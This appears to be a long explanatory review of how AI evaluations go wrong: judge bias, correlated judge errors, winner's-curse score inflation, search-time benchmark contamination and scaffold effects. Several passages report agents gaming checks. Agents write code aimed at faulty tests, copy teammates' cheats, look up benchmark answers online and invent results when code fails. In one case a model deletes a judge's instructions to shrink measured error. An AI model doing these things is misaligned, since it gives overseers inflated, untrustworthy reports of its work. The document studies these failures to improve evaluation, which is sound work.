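This is a small pilot with one agent model, so its percentages are uncertain. The judge accepted 4 of 10 harmful changes and 5 of 8 helpful ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The outside evaluator's zero is true by definition, because the pilot used the same count to decide which changes to keep and later to score those decisions. Park and Choi also changed their definition of a mirage after drafting their plan. The draft counted only accepted changes with exactly no effect. Under that definition all three versions score zero, because every bad change accepted in the main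 task did harm.

A more basic objection is that the researchers invented the simulated users' preferences, and a judge can't reasonably be expected to guess them. Park and Choi reply that people also guess badly, since by some reports about two thirds of the ideas that experts find plausible fail to help in real online experiments. That makes the direction of the result believable, but the size of the gap still depends on their simulator.

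The count was also an imperfect goal. Removing email verification raised it, so the study scored the judge's rejection of that change as a mistake. The judge had objected that the change would bring in unverified accounts, which a real business might consider a good reason to reject it.

### How a score can rise without any improvement

Luck alone can produce a rising score if a loop keeps whichever version scores best. Suppose four versions of a prompt are equally good, each giving the right answer half the time, and the loop tests each on 16 questions. The typical random error in each score is

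√(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) = 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points.

If the errors are independent, the highest of four scores will be, on average, about 1.03 standard errors above the true value. The winner therefore appears about 13 points better than it is. With 256 questions, the difference is about 3 points.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found overstatements of this size in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. When the loops used 16 questions to select rewrites, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on fresh questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These loops marked answers against a key, so a biased judge did not cause the gap. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposed rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setup. Testing the first and last versions of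 the instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used removed the average bias in the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

Park and Choi's simulator had no random noise, but sign-ups on a real website vary from day to day. Even an outside evaluator would sometimes accept a change that hadn't helped if it accepted every change followed by a rise in sign-ups.

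A model judge adds a second source of false progress, because the writer can learn to earn high scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that it can happen within a single conversation, with no further training. They had one model act as both author and judge, revising 23 college application essays five times each. Human graders with a background in the humanities scored the essays by the same written criteria, without seeing the earlier drafts.

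When GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human graders' scores, which fell in the last round. The two sets of scores both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw a single essay and none of the conversation gave scores close to the human graders'. The gap was clearest when author and judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, and it was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores for its later drafts rose. Both models are old, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect is today. Evaluators can still check for the effect with little extra work by having the same judge score the final draft again in a fresh conversation.

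A fresh conversation won't help if the judge can't recognise the better draft. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into web code, score its own work and revise it seven times. A program then compared all eight versions with the correct table. On 476 financial tables, always picking the best version would have raised accuracy by about 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. Picking by the judge's score lowered it by 0.006 to 0.018, depending on the rule for ties. GPT and Claude judges, which rescored smaller samples, did not clearly beat a random choice either.

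The loop sometimes breaks the scoring itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which one model, the judge, rated computer code from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones. The second model eventually deleted the instructions. The judge then returned prose without ratings, which the system counted as a 3. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.

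Automatic tests can have the same problem. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes early experiments in which agents tried to speed up programs for graphics chips and to improve algorithms. In 73.8% of the graphics-chip cases and 46.8% of the algorithm cases, the score available to the agent rose without a gain on the real task.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

An outside evaluation may use a language model as judge, and the same model may be the product's critic. If models favour their own work, the evaluation will overstate the product's quality.

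A judge's favouritism towards its own answers is hard to measure. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports how often judges chose their own answer when it was objectively worse. On a set of programming exercises, the averages for eleven models ranged from about 40% to 68%. But a judge that couldn't tell good code from bad would choose its own about half the time, even without favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing a judge's votes for itself with its votes in matching cases about another model. Only 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant, although they made up about 90% of the total measured effect.

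Later studies built this kind of comparison into their design. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used yes-or-no criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passed a particular test. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. Such errors were rare, since its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, and a few of the other judges showed no bias towards their own code. On a medical chat benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

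In the most recent test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight current models ranked each other's answers and their own to 620 questions from practising doctors. The paper compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that a model would not look biased just because its answers were good. Every judge favoured itself, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B.

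The bias appeared in that test even though the authors' names were hidden, so hiding them is not a remedy. Revealing them reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. The study shows that changing the judge changes the ranking in a predictable direction, but it can't show which judges were closer to the truth because the doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers.

### Two judges with the same blind spot

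A judge doesn't need to favour its own model to cause trouble. If it misread a task as the product's critic, it may misread it again as the evaluator's judge. Suppose a product makes 100 errors and its critic misses 20% of them, so 20 reach the user. The evaluator's judge also misses 20% of errors. If the two judges' mistakes are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4 of the original 100.

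The evaluator finds 16 of the 20 remaining errors. But if the two judges have identical blind spots, the evaluator misses all 20, and the product appears to have no errors.

Real pairs of judges fall somewhere in between. When each judge misses a share p of errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical), the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

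*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations on tasks where a judge picks the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their average error correlation was 0.56. With that correlation, about 13 of the 100 errors in the example would get past both judges, more than three times as many as if the judges were independent.

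Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. A standard formula converts n judges with average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges. The models were judging whether one sentence follows from another, which people often disagree about, so some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion. The models were equivalent to about the same number of independent judges when choosing the better of two responses.

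Evidence is mixed on whether a judge from another company is safer. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, reports error correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation among leading models was almost the same across companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, but the small models were also much less accurate, and a mixed panel of eleven models scored slightly below the three leading models from different companies (91.5% against 93.3%). An evaluator therefore needs some cases that people or a reliable program have already checked, to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes the judges share.

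Advani's study of false claims of success gives another reason to choose those cases from the agent's real failures. It found that model judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. A critic and an outside judge could both make that mistake about the same transcript, even if they came from different companies.

### When agents see each other's verdicts

Some products use teams of agents that read and build on each other's work, so a verdict on one agent's work becomes part of another agent's input. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the effects of this in 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

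The agents received programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. Their instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code aimed at the faulty test to pass it. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. In most versions, an automatic label showed whether each submission had been accepted, and acceptance depended only on the visible tests.

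The main results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, were:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat after review by another agent, which nearly always rejected it | 34% |

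The rows come from several experiments, so the smaller differences between them may not mean much. To isolate the effect of the label, Vaid showed agents identical cheating code and changed only whether the record marked it as accepted or rejected. Agents were far more likely to copy the code when it was marked as accepted, but most still copied it when it was marked as rejected, since it still showed them how to pass the test.

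The last row is the closest to a product that reviews its own work. The reviewer was the same model as the workers, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. An evaluator who tested only the reviewer would have missed the later cheating.

Some agents cheated without an example. In teams with an empty record, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the scaffold's prompt saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and didn't receive it. The sentence therefore accounted for most of what looked like an effect of teamwork.

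Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat in the record for their first problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though its record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% cheated on the second problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect depended on the conversation itself. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

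Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Testing one agent alone would have correctly predicted how that model behaved in the team, but the prediction would have been badly wrong for GPT-5.6 Luna. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

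Every task was a programming problem with a broken test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages don't show how common this is in deployed products. But the results show that anyone evaluating a team of agents has to record which work each agent could see and how it was labelled. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record would be a more direct fix, but Vaid did not test it.

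## Web search during a test: looking up the answer

Vaid's agents copied a cheat because it was in their team's shared record. An agent with web access can read far more, including the questions and answers for many public benchmarks. The final score is the same whether the agent worked out an answer or found it on a page.

### What HAL's transcripts showed

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL, compares AI agents on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs with nine models, which cost about $40,000. HAL's software gives every agent the same simple interface, runs hundreds of tests at once on separate virtual machines, and records each call to a model with its cost. The researchers ran several benchmarks under two scaffolds, which gave later researchers data on how much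 the scaffold matters. To save money, they ran most combinations only once, so small differences between HAL's scores mean little.

The logs contained 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), far too much for people to read, so the researchers used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches transcripts for behaviour the user describes. They wrote questions about six kinds of behaviour, such as breaking an instruction, double-checking a result or cheating, and refined the wording until most questions were full decision trees. GPT-5 then applied the questions to 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks.

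People checked 116 of the flagged runs, covering three of the questions, and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. They did not measure how many cases GPT-5 had missed, which would have required reading long transcripts it hadn't flagged. The three questions did not include the one about cheating, and GPT-5 was one of the nine models tested. The findings are therefore better evidence that a behaviour occurs than of how often it occurs.

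AssistantBench tests whether agents can find facts on the web. In eight cases the agent found the benchmark's own answer, either on HuggingFace, a site where researchers share datasets, or in an online archive of research papers. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was looking for the restaurant open at 11pm on Wednesdays that was closest to a Connecticut park. It found that exact question in a dataset, with the answer "McDonald's", and noted that the dataset seemed to be for testing AI systems. It then searched for the restaurant's opening hours to confirm the answer. In the other two runs that Kapoor and colleagues publish, the agent carried on without using what it had found, so not all eight cases inflated the agent's score.

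Agents also took shortcuts that didn't need the web. CORE-Bench requires an agent to run the code behind a published paper and report the results. When the code wouldn't run, some agents guessed the results or typed plausible numbers into the program.

On τ-bench's simulated airline desk, agents paid for flights with the wrong credit card. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. Scores don't reflect how serious such errors are. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that gives up and to one that leaks a customer's card details.

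The transcripts also revealed a fault in the test. The official τ-bench code includes a scaffold that puts worked examples in the model's input, and the file of examples contained items from the test set. The researchers noticed this after spending about $1,000 on these runs, and they threw out all the scores. The wrong-card mistakes come from the same runs. They still show that agents can make such mistakes, but not how often an agent would make them without the leaked examples.

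### From solving a question to finding a page

The τ-bench answers leaked through the scaffold. In tests that allow web search, answers leak through the tools, which changes the ability the test measures.

Suppose a benchmark contains a hard chemistry question. Without search, the model has to recall the relevant facts and reason from them to an answer. With search, it writes a query, often using words from the question, and gets back a list of addresses with short extracts. It picks one to open, and the scaffold adds the text of that page to the model's input. If the page is a reference article, the model still has to work out how the facts apply, but if it is a copy of the benchmark, the model only has to find the question and copy the answer. The result then depends on whether the search engine has indexed the copy and whether the model recognises it, and hardly at all on the model's ability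 in chemistry.

When a model looks up a test's answers on the web during the test, researchers call it search-time contamination. It differs from training contamination, where the answers were in the text the model learned from. A model can't have learned the answers to a benchmark published after its training ended, but it can still look them up.

Suppose a system solves 60% of questions unaided, and 10 out of 100 questions have answers online that it always finds and copies. It gets those 10 right and solves 60% of the other 90, which is 54, so it scores 64%. In general, if a is the unaided accuracy and q the share of questions with answers that the system finds, the score is

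S = a(1 − q) + q = a + q(1 − a).

This assumes that the 10 questions are as hard as the rest and that search doesn't help in any other way. The score stays at 60% if the system could have solved all 10 anyway, and rises to 70% if it could have solved none of them. The evaluator therefore needs to know which questions leaked as well as how many.

The formula also shows that strong systems gain less from a leak. A system that solves 97% of questions unaided would reach only 98.8% if it found the answers to 60% of the questions.

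### How often agents find the answers

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues tested three Perplexity search agents. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a HuggingFace page whose URL contained the benchmark's name. This happened on about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), about 1% in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 2% to 4% in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On HLE, one agent's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest, and another's was 20 points higher.

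To check whether those questions were simply easier, the researchers reran them with HuggingFace blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole exam is about half a point. That is small, but developers sometimes claim first place by margins not much larger.

Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a HuggingFace page, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read the site's previews. A low contamination rate may therefore reflect the search tool rather than the model.

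An agent can look up answers without a search tool. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in late 2025 that some agents in its tests had looked up solutions by typing commands, using an internet connection that was often there for installing software. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a secret string, GPT-5 used online solutions to solve challenges three times and o3 did so once. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix old bugs in real software. On two of 498 tasks, o3 read a newer version of the code, in which someone had already fixed the bug. People confirmed each case, though CAISI warns that its tool may have missed others. CAISI calls this cheating, but its Cybench instructions hadn't told the models not to look up solutions.

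BrowseComp's 1,266 questions are meant to require long web searches, but finding the benchmark's own answers online still defeats the purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records two corrections to its BrowseComp scores, made after an improved check found cases that the first check had missed. For a single agent, Anthropic marked three more answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, the check found 11 suspect answers. Marking them all wrong would have lowered the score by nearly 0.9 points, but Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The team still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. In a similar correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reran 11 questions and the team got five right.

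The largest leaks so far are in medical tests, which exam-preparation sites and forums copy widely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, recorded every page that Alibaba's Tongyi agent opened and used a language model to judge whether each page gave the answer. For commercial agents, they had only a list of visited pages, which they checked by hand.

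| Agent and test | Search off | Search on | Questions with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi on MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 3% |
| Tongyi on MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24% |
| Tongyi on MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 1% |
| Gemini on 100 MedQA questions | 97% | 99% | 60% |
| Step on the same 100 questions | 92% | 93% | 9% |

The gain from search does not reliably indicate the amount of leakage. Gemini visited pages with the answers to 60 of the 100 questions, but it had almost no room to improve. Tongyi gained 12 points on MedXpertQA while finding leaked answers to 1% of the questions, so copying those answers can explain one point at most. Even on MedMCQA, excluding every question with a leaked answer would lower Tongyi's score only from about 87% to 85%.

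Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4% on 149 questions from HLE. This matches the gap between Tongyi's score on all 149 (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which no search returned a web address associated with benchmarks (20.8%). But Tongyi opened a page with an explicit answer for only three of the 149, which could add two points at most. The two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty.

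Not every pipeline with search has this problem. *Agent2World* (2025) describes a system that writes simulations as code and includes a web researcher. The paper reports that a check of everything the system retrieved found no ten-token passage matching the reference solutions, although a reworded solution would have passed that check.

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) recommends asking separately whether the answers were available for training, whether the agent could reach them during the test, and whether the test software itself supplied them. An audit of HAL and SWE-bench Verified along these lines found "broad susceptibility but fewer confirmed incidents". The other evidence also shows that agents can often reach the answers, but that confirmed copying has usually changed scores by a point or less, except on old tests with many copies online.

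### Is looking things up a fair method?

Someone using a search assistant wants the right answer and may not care whether the model derived it. A developer can reasonably object that a test without search evaluates a product nobody uses, especially since retrieval can change other behaviour, such as whether a model refuses a request. CAISI partly agrees. It notes that full internet access may be the most realistic condition for measuring the best an agent can do, and it saw agents use the web for ordinary tasks such as reading software documentation.

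This argument justifies reading reference pages but not copying an answer key. A benchmark stands in for questions users will ask later. Pages with the benchmark's answers often exist only because somebody published the benchmark. A patient with an unusual set of symptoms has no such page to find, and a programmer with a new bug can't download next year's version of the software to see the fix. In the example above, the system would answer new questions correctly 60% of the time, so 64% is the wrong forecast even for a product with search switched on.

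The line is less clear for common questions. Many people ask things that a website has already answered word for word, and finding that page helps them. An evaluator who wants the score to reflect this should draw test questions from actual requests, so that such questions appear as often as they do in use. Han and colleagues suggest testing search agents on benchmarks designed for search, such as BrowseComp. That is sensible, but Anthropic's corrections show that these benchmarks leak too.

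Copying can also be a weakness in the product. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a Perplexity agent dropped its own incorrect calculation in favour of the correct answer it found in a HuggingFace dataset. An agent that defers to a page so readily might also do so when the page is wrong, yet the habit would raise its benchmark score.

### What each remedy misses

Blocking websites is the most direct remedy, but answers get copied elsewhere. The official copies of HLE and GPQA on HuggingFace are available only on request, but other users had uploaded open copies. Some of them had also removed the marker text that helps developers keep a benchmark out of training data. When Han and colleagues blocked HuggingFace, the agents kept most of their gains from search. Limiting search to pages older than the benchmark also lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA, which suggests that newer pages had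 helped. However, that filter depends on dates that many pages lack.

A blocklist can be too broad as well as too narrow. On MedMCQA, Tongyi's searches returned an address associated with benchmarks or exam sites for about three quarters of the questions, but Tongyi opened an explicit answer for only a quarter. Blocking every such address would also remove useful pages. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, and for hacking tests it lets agents install software and visit a list of approved sites. Going offline doesn't remove answers already inside the test. CAISI's agents once found a Cybench solution in a configuration file, and HAL's leaked examples were in the scaffold.

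Keeping the questions private prevents people from posting copies. Scale AI, where Han and colleagues work, says that HLE has a private set for checking whether models have been overfitted to the public one. But the answer to a private question may still be online if the question came from a public source. An agent from the company Valyu found no leaked answers on MedQA, apparently because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%. Private questions can also leak when someone publishes an agent's search logs, and outsiders can't check the questions for errors. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues for a steady supply of new questions written after the models' training ended. Those are safer for a while, but scores from different months then come from different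 tests.

Running the test with search on and off takes little effort and is worth reporting, but the difference in scores includes gains from both honest research and copying. On HLE, search roughly tripled the score of Perplexity's strongest research agent, and no one can tell from those two scores how much of the gain was legitimate. Switching search off may also handicap an agent trained to use it. Rerunning only the contaminated questions with the leaking pages blocked, as Han and colleagues and Anthropic did, gives a much better estimate, but the evaluator must first identify those questions, usually by reading transcripts.

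For transcript review, CAISI suggests starting with a model that flags too much, such as any use of the internet, and having people check the flags and refine the instructions. Reviewers did better when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several models, although the earlier evidence on shared mistakes suggests that this will help less than it would if the models made mistakes independently. By reading other evaluators' transcripts, CAISI also discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without.

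The method is now feasible for fairly large tests. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), agents wrote programs to solve logic puzzles, and a script searched 567 runs for commands that used the network. One model read the transcripts, the finished programs were then checked, and a stronger model assessed the suspicious cases. The first two checks flagged seven runs. People reviewed every run that the stronger model labelled as cheating.

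Transcript review still misses cases. Anthropic had a model read every HLE transcript for Opus 4.6 and had people check what it flagged, but a later version of the check found three more cases. The detector Wang and colleagues used missed one in six leaks on the test where people had labelled them all. Outside evaluators of commercial products often can't see the queries or the page text. Reviewers also can't tell from a transcript that the model learned an answer in training.

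Finding a leaked answer in a transcript doesn't prove that it changed the result, as HAL's examples showed. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) tests for this effect by comparing runs in which the agent receives a correct value with matched runs in which it receives an incorrect one. If the score rises only with the correct value, the gain came from the supplied answer rather than from having extra text.

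## One benchmark run under three scaffolds

Parts of a scaffold other than the search tool can also affect a benchmark score. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models on the same questions under three scaffolds. For one model, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 14 points, or 28 points excluding runs stopped by a software defect. Studies of coding agents have mostly found smaller gaps.

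### The questions and the scaffolds

GAIA is a benchmark of 466 questions for general-purpose assistants. Answering them can take web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One question asks for the last word before the second chorus of a Michael Jackson song, which the agent has to identify from its place among an album's singles. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from Level 2, the two easier of GAIA's three levels, all with public answers. A program marks the answers, so the scores don't depend on a model judge.

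The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model takes an action, such as a search, reads the result and decides what to do next. Starace used a ready-made version without changes.

The planner-actor-rater scaffold is a critique-and-revise loop in which one model plays three roles. The planner writes a short list of next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater checks the answer. If the rater rejects the answer, the planner uses the rater's reason to revise the plan.

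The planner-then-executor scaffold, which has no critic, first has the model write a detailed plan without using tools. It then puts the plan in a fresh prompt, and the same model follows it.

The five models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each had three attempts at each of the 139 questions under each of the three scaffolds, for a total of 6,255 planned runs. Of these, 5,907 finished. All 348 unfinished runs were with Claude models, and one defect stopped 314 of them. The Level 2 scores below count unfinished runs as wrong, while the figures in brackets exclude the 314 runs stopped by the defect.

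| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) |

In the bracketed figures, GPT-5.5 scores highest under ReAct, Opus under planner-actor-rater and Gemini under planner-then-executor. Planner-then-executor raised Gemini's score by 17 points and lowered Haiku's by 9, so its effect depends on the model and no single number describes it.

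### How the predictions fared

Starace published four predictions before collecting any data. One was that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more between its best and worst scaffolds on Level 1. Haiku's gap was 23 points. The prediction was easy to meet because only one of the five models had to show such a gap, and because the best score minus the worst can never be negative. Chance alone would give three equally good scaffolds with independent errors an average gap of about 1.7 standard errors. The confidence interval for GPT-5.5's 4-point gap on Level 1 excludes zero, even though no two of its scaffolds differ significantly.

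The prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold failed on Level 2. Without the runs that the defect stopped, the Level 1 gaps shrank with model size, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2 they were 26, 22 and 28. A poor scaffold may hold a strong model back more on hard questions, or Opus may have had little room to improve on the easy ones. Starace's data aren't enough to tell which. Coding results fit the prediction better. In leaderboard data that *Beyond the Model* (2026) analyses, switching from a minimal scaffold to the more complex OpenHands added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for its successor.

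Starace also expected planner-actor-rater to beat ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1. On Level 2, it was clearly better for Opus and Haiku, but the gains for Gemini and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. With the stopped runs excluded, it was also clearly better for Sonnet on Level 2, but Sonnet gained on Level 1 too, contrary to the prediction. The last prediction was that planner-then-executor would do best on questions with attached documents. This held in only one of ten combinations of model and level, and that result disappeared when the stopped runs were excluded. Only 16 questions had such attachments, so this was a weak test.

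The scaffolds that planned also made fewer tool calls. On Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 per run, against 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. Gemini with planner-then-executor was the most accurate and cheapest combination, at $0.23 per correct answer, while Sonnet with planner-actor-rater cost $1.20.

Starace reports that planner-actor-rater recovered from tool errors more often than ReAct, averaging 57% across models to ReAct's 38%. But Haiku's 100% under planner-actor-rater comes from a single run, and without Haiku both scaffolds average 43%.

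### Why Opus has two gaps

Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that Anthropic's own client software didn't recognise. The error occurred when a model tried to fetch a web page whose address was no longer in the conversation because the software had removed older tool calls to save space. The client failed to read the reply, the next request sent the faulty record back, and the service rejected it, which ended the run without an answer. Starace patched the client for the third round of attempts, but runs still ended after the same error.

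On Level 2, the defect stopped 43 of Opus's 258 planner-actor-rater runs and none of its ReAct runs. The two gaps come from different ways of counting those 43:

- ReAct: 144 / 258 = 55.8%
- Planner-actor-rater, all runs: 180 / 258 = 69.8%, a gap of 14 points
- Planner-actor-rater without the 43: 180 / 215 = 83.7%, a gap of 28 points

The smaller figure counts all 43 runs as failures. The larger one counts them as succeeding at the same rate as the other 215, which is probably too generous. To be among the 43, a run had to be long enough for the software to start removing old tool calls, so these were probably harder questions than average. If Opus had got 56% of them right, which was its success rate under ReAct, planner-actor-rater would have scored 79%, 23 points more than ReAct.

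Starace repeated the analysis on only the 80 questions that every combination of model and scaffold had finished at least once, and found a gap of 13.7 points. This analysis has the same bias because it still counts the stopped runs on those questions as wrong, so it is not good evidence for the smaller figure. None of Opus's first attempts hit the defect, so comparing only first attempts would be a cleaner test, though with a third of the data.

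On Level 1, by contrast, the defect created a gap between scaffolds. Opus scored 83.0% with ReAct and 70.4% with planner-then-executor, but excluding the 25 stopped runs raises the second score to 83.6% and puts all three scaffolds within 3 points of each other. An evaluator who saw only the final scores would have concluded that planning harms Opus on easy questions.

### Different tools, no reasoning, one author

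The defect didn't affect ReAct, apparently because ReAct had different tools. That difference is a more serious problem for the comparison than the defect. ReAct used a web browser that keeps its place between actions, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Every comparison with ReAct, including both of Opus's gaps, therefore changes the tools as well as the loop.

Planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor had the same tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of structure better. Opus's Level 2 scores differ by 4 points, or by 1 point without the stopped runs, and either difference could be chance. Two other models showed clear differences in opposite directions. Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor, and Haiku scored 20 points higher with planner-actor-rater. The structure of the loop can therefore matter a good deal, but the experiment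 doesn't show that it caused Opus's gap.

Starace had planned to run the models with reasoning on, but switched it off to control costs. Reasoning was off for every scaffold, so the change doesn't favour one by design. But a scaffold that makes the model write a plan may replace some of the missing reasoning, and would then help less in a product that has reasoning on. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports a hint of this effect. Switching off reasoning in a small Qwen model lowered its score by 11 points under one coding scaffold and raised it by 2 and 3 points under two others. The 11-point drop is only five of the 45 tasks, though.

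One person wrote the prompts, ran the experiment and analysed the results, so nobody else checked whether ReAct had been tuned enough for a fair comparison. Registering the predictions limited how far the analysis could drift, and Starace lists the departures from the plan, including skipping a final test on GAIA's private questions. That test would have helped because the models could have memorised the public answers or found them online, and the scaffolds had different search tools.

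### Smaller gaps in coding tests

In February 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back. It compared them with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI tune for their own models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of tasks, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% success. It ran Opus 4.5 under ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 under Triframe and Codex. Triframe is a METR scaffold with advisers and raters, and Starace loosely modelled planner-actor-rater on it.

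To see how much the results depended on the choice of tasks, METR redrew the tasks at random many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, which is about what two equal scaffolds would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

The transcripts suggest why products may not do well in this kind of test. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. Opus in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. People usually check in on these products as they work, but METR's tasks give the agent no human input.

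METR's test could have missed a moderate benefit. The comparison was also fairly demanding, because METR tested each product against whichever of its own two scaffolds seemed to suit the model better. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 had done better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Starace found the reverse, with Opus 4.7 gaining from raters and GPT-5.5 hardly gaining at all. The tasks and model versions differ, but the conflicting results are a reason to doubt Starace's suggestion that model family determines which models benefit from a multi-role scaffold.

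A study from July 2026 also looked at cost. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models under three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each:

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
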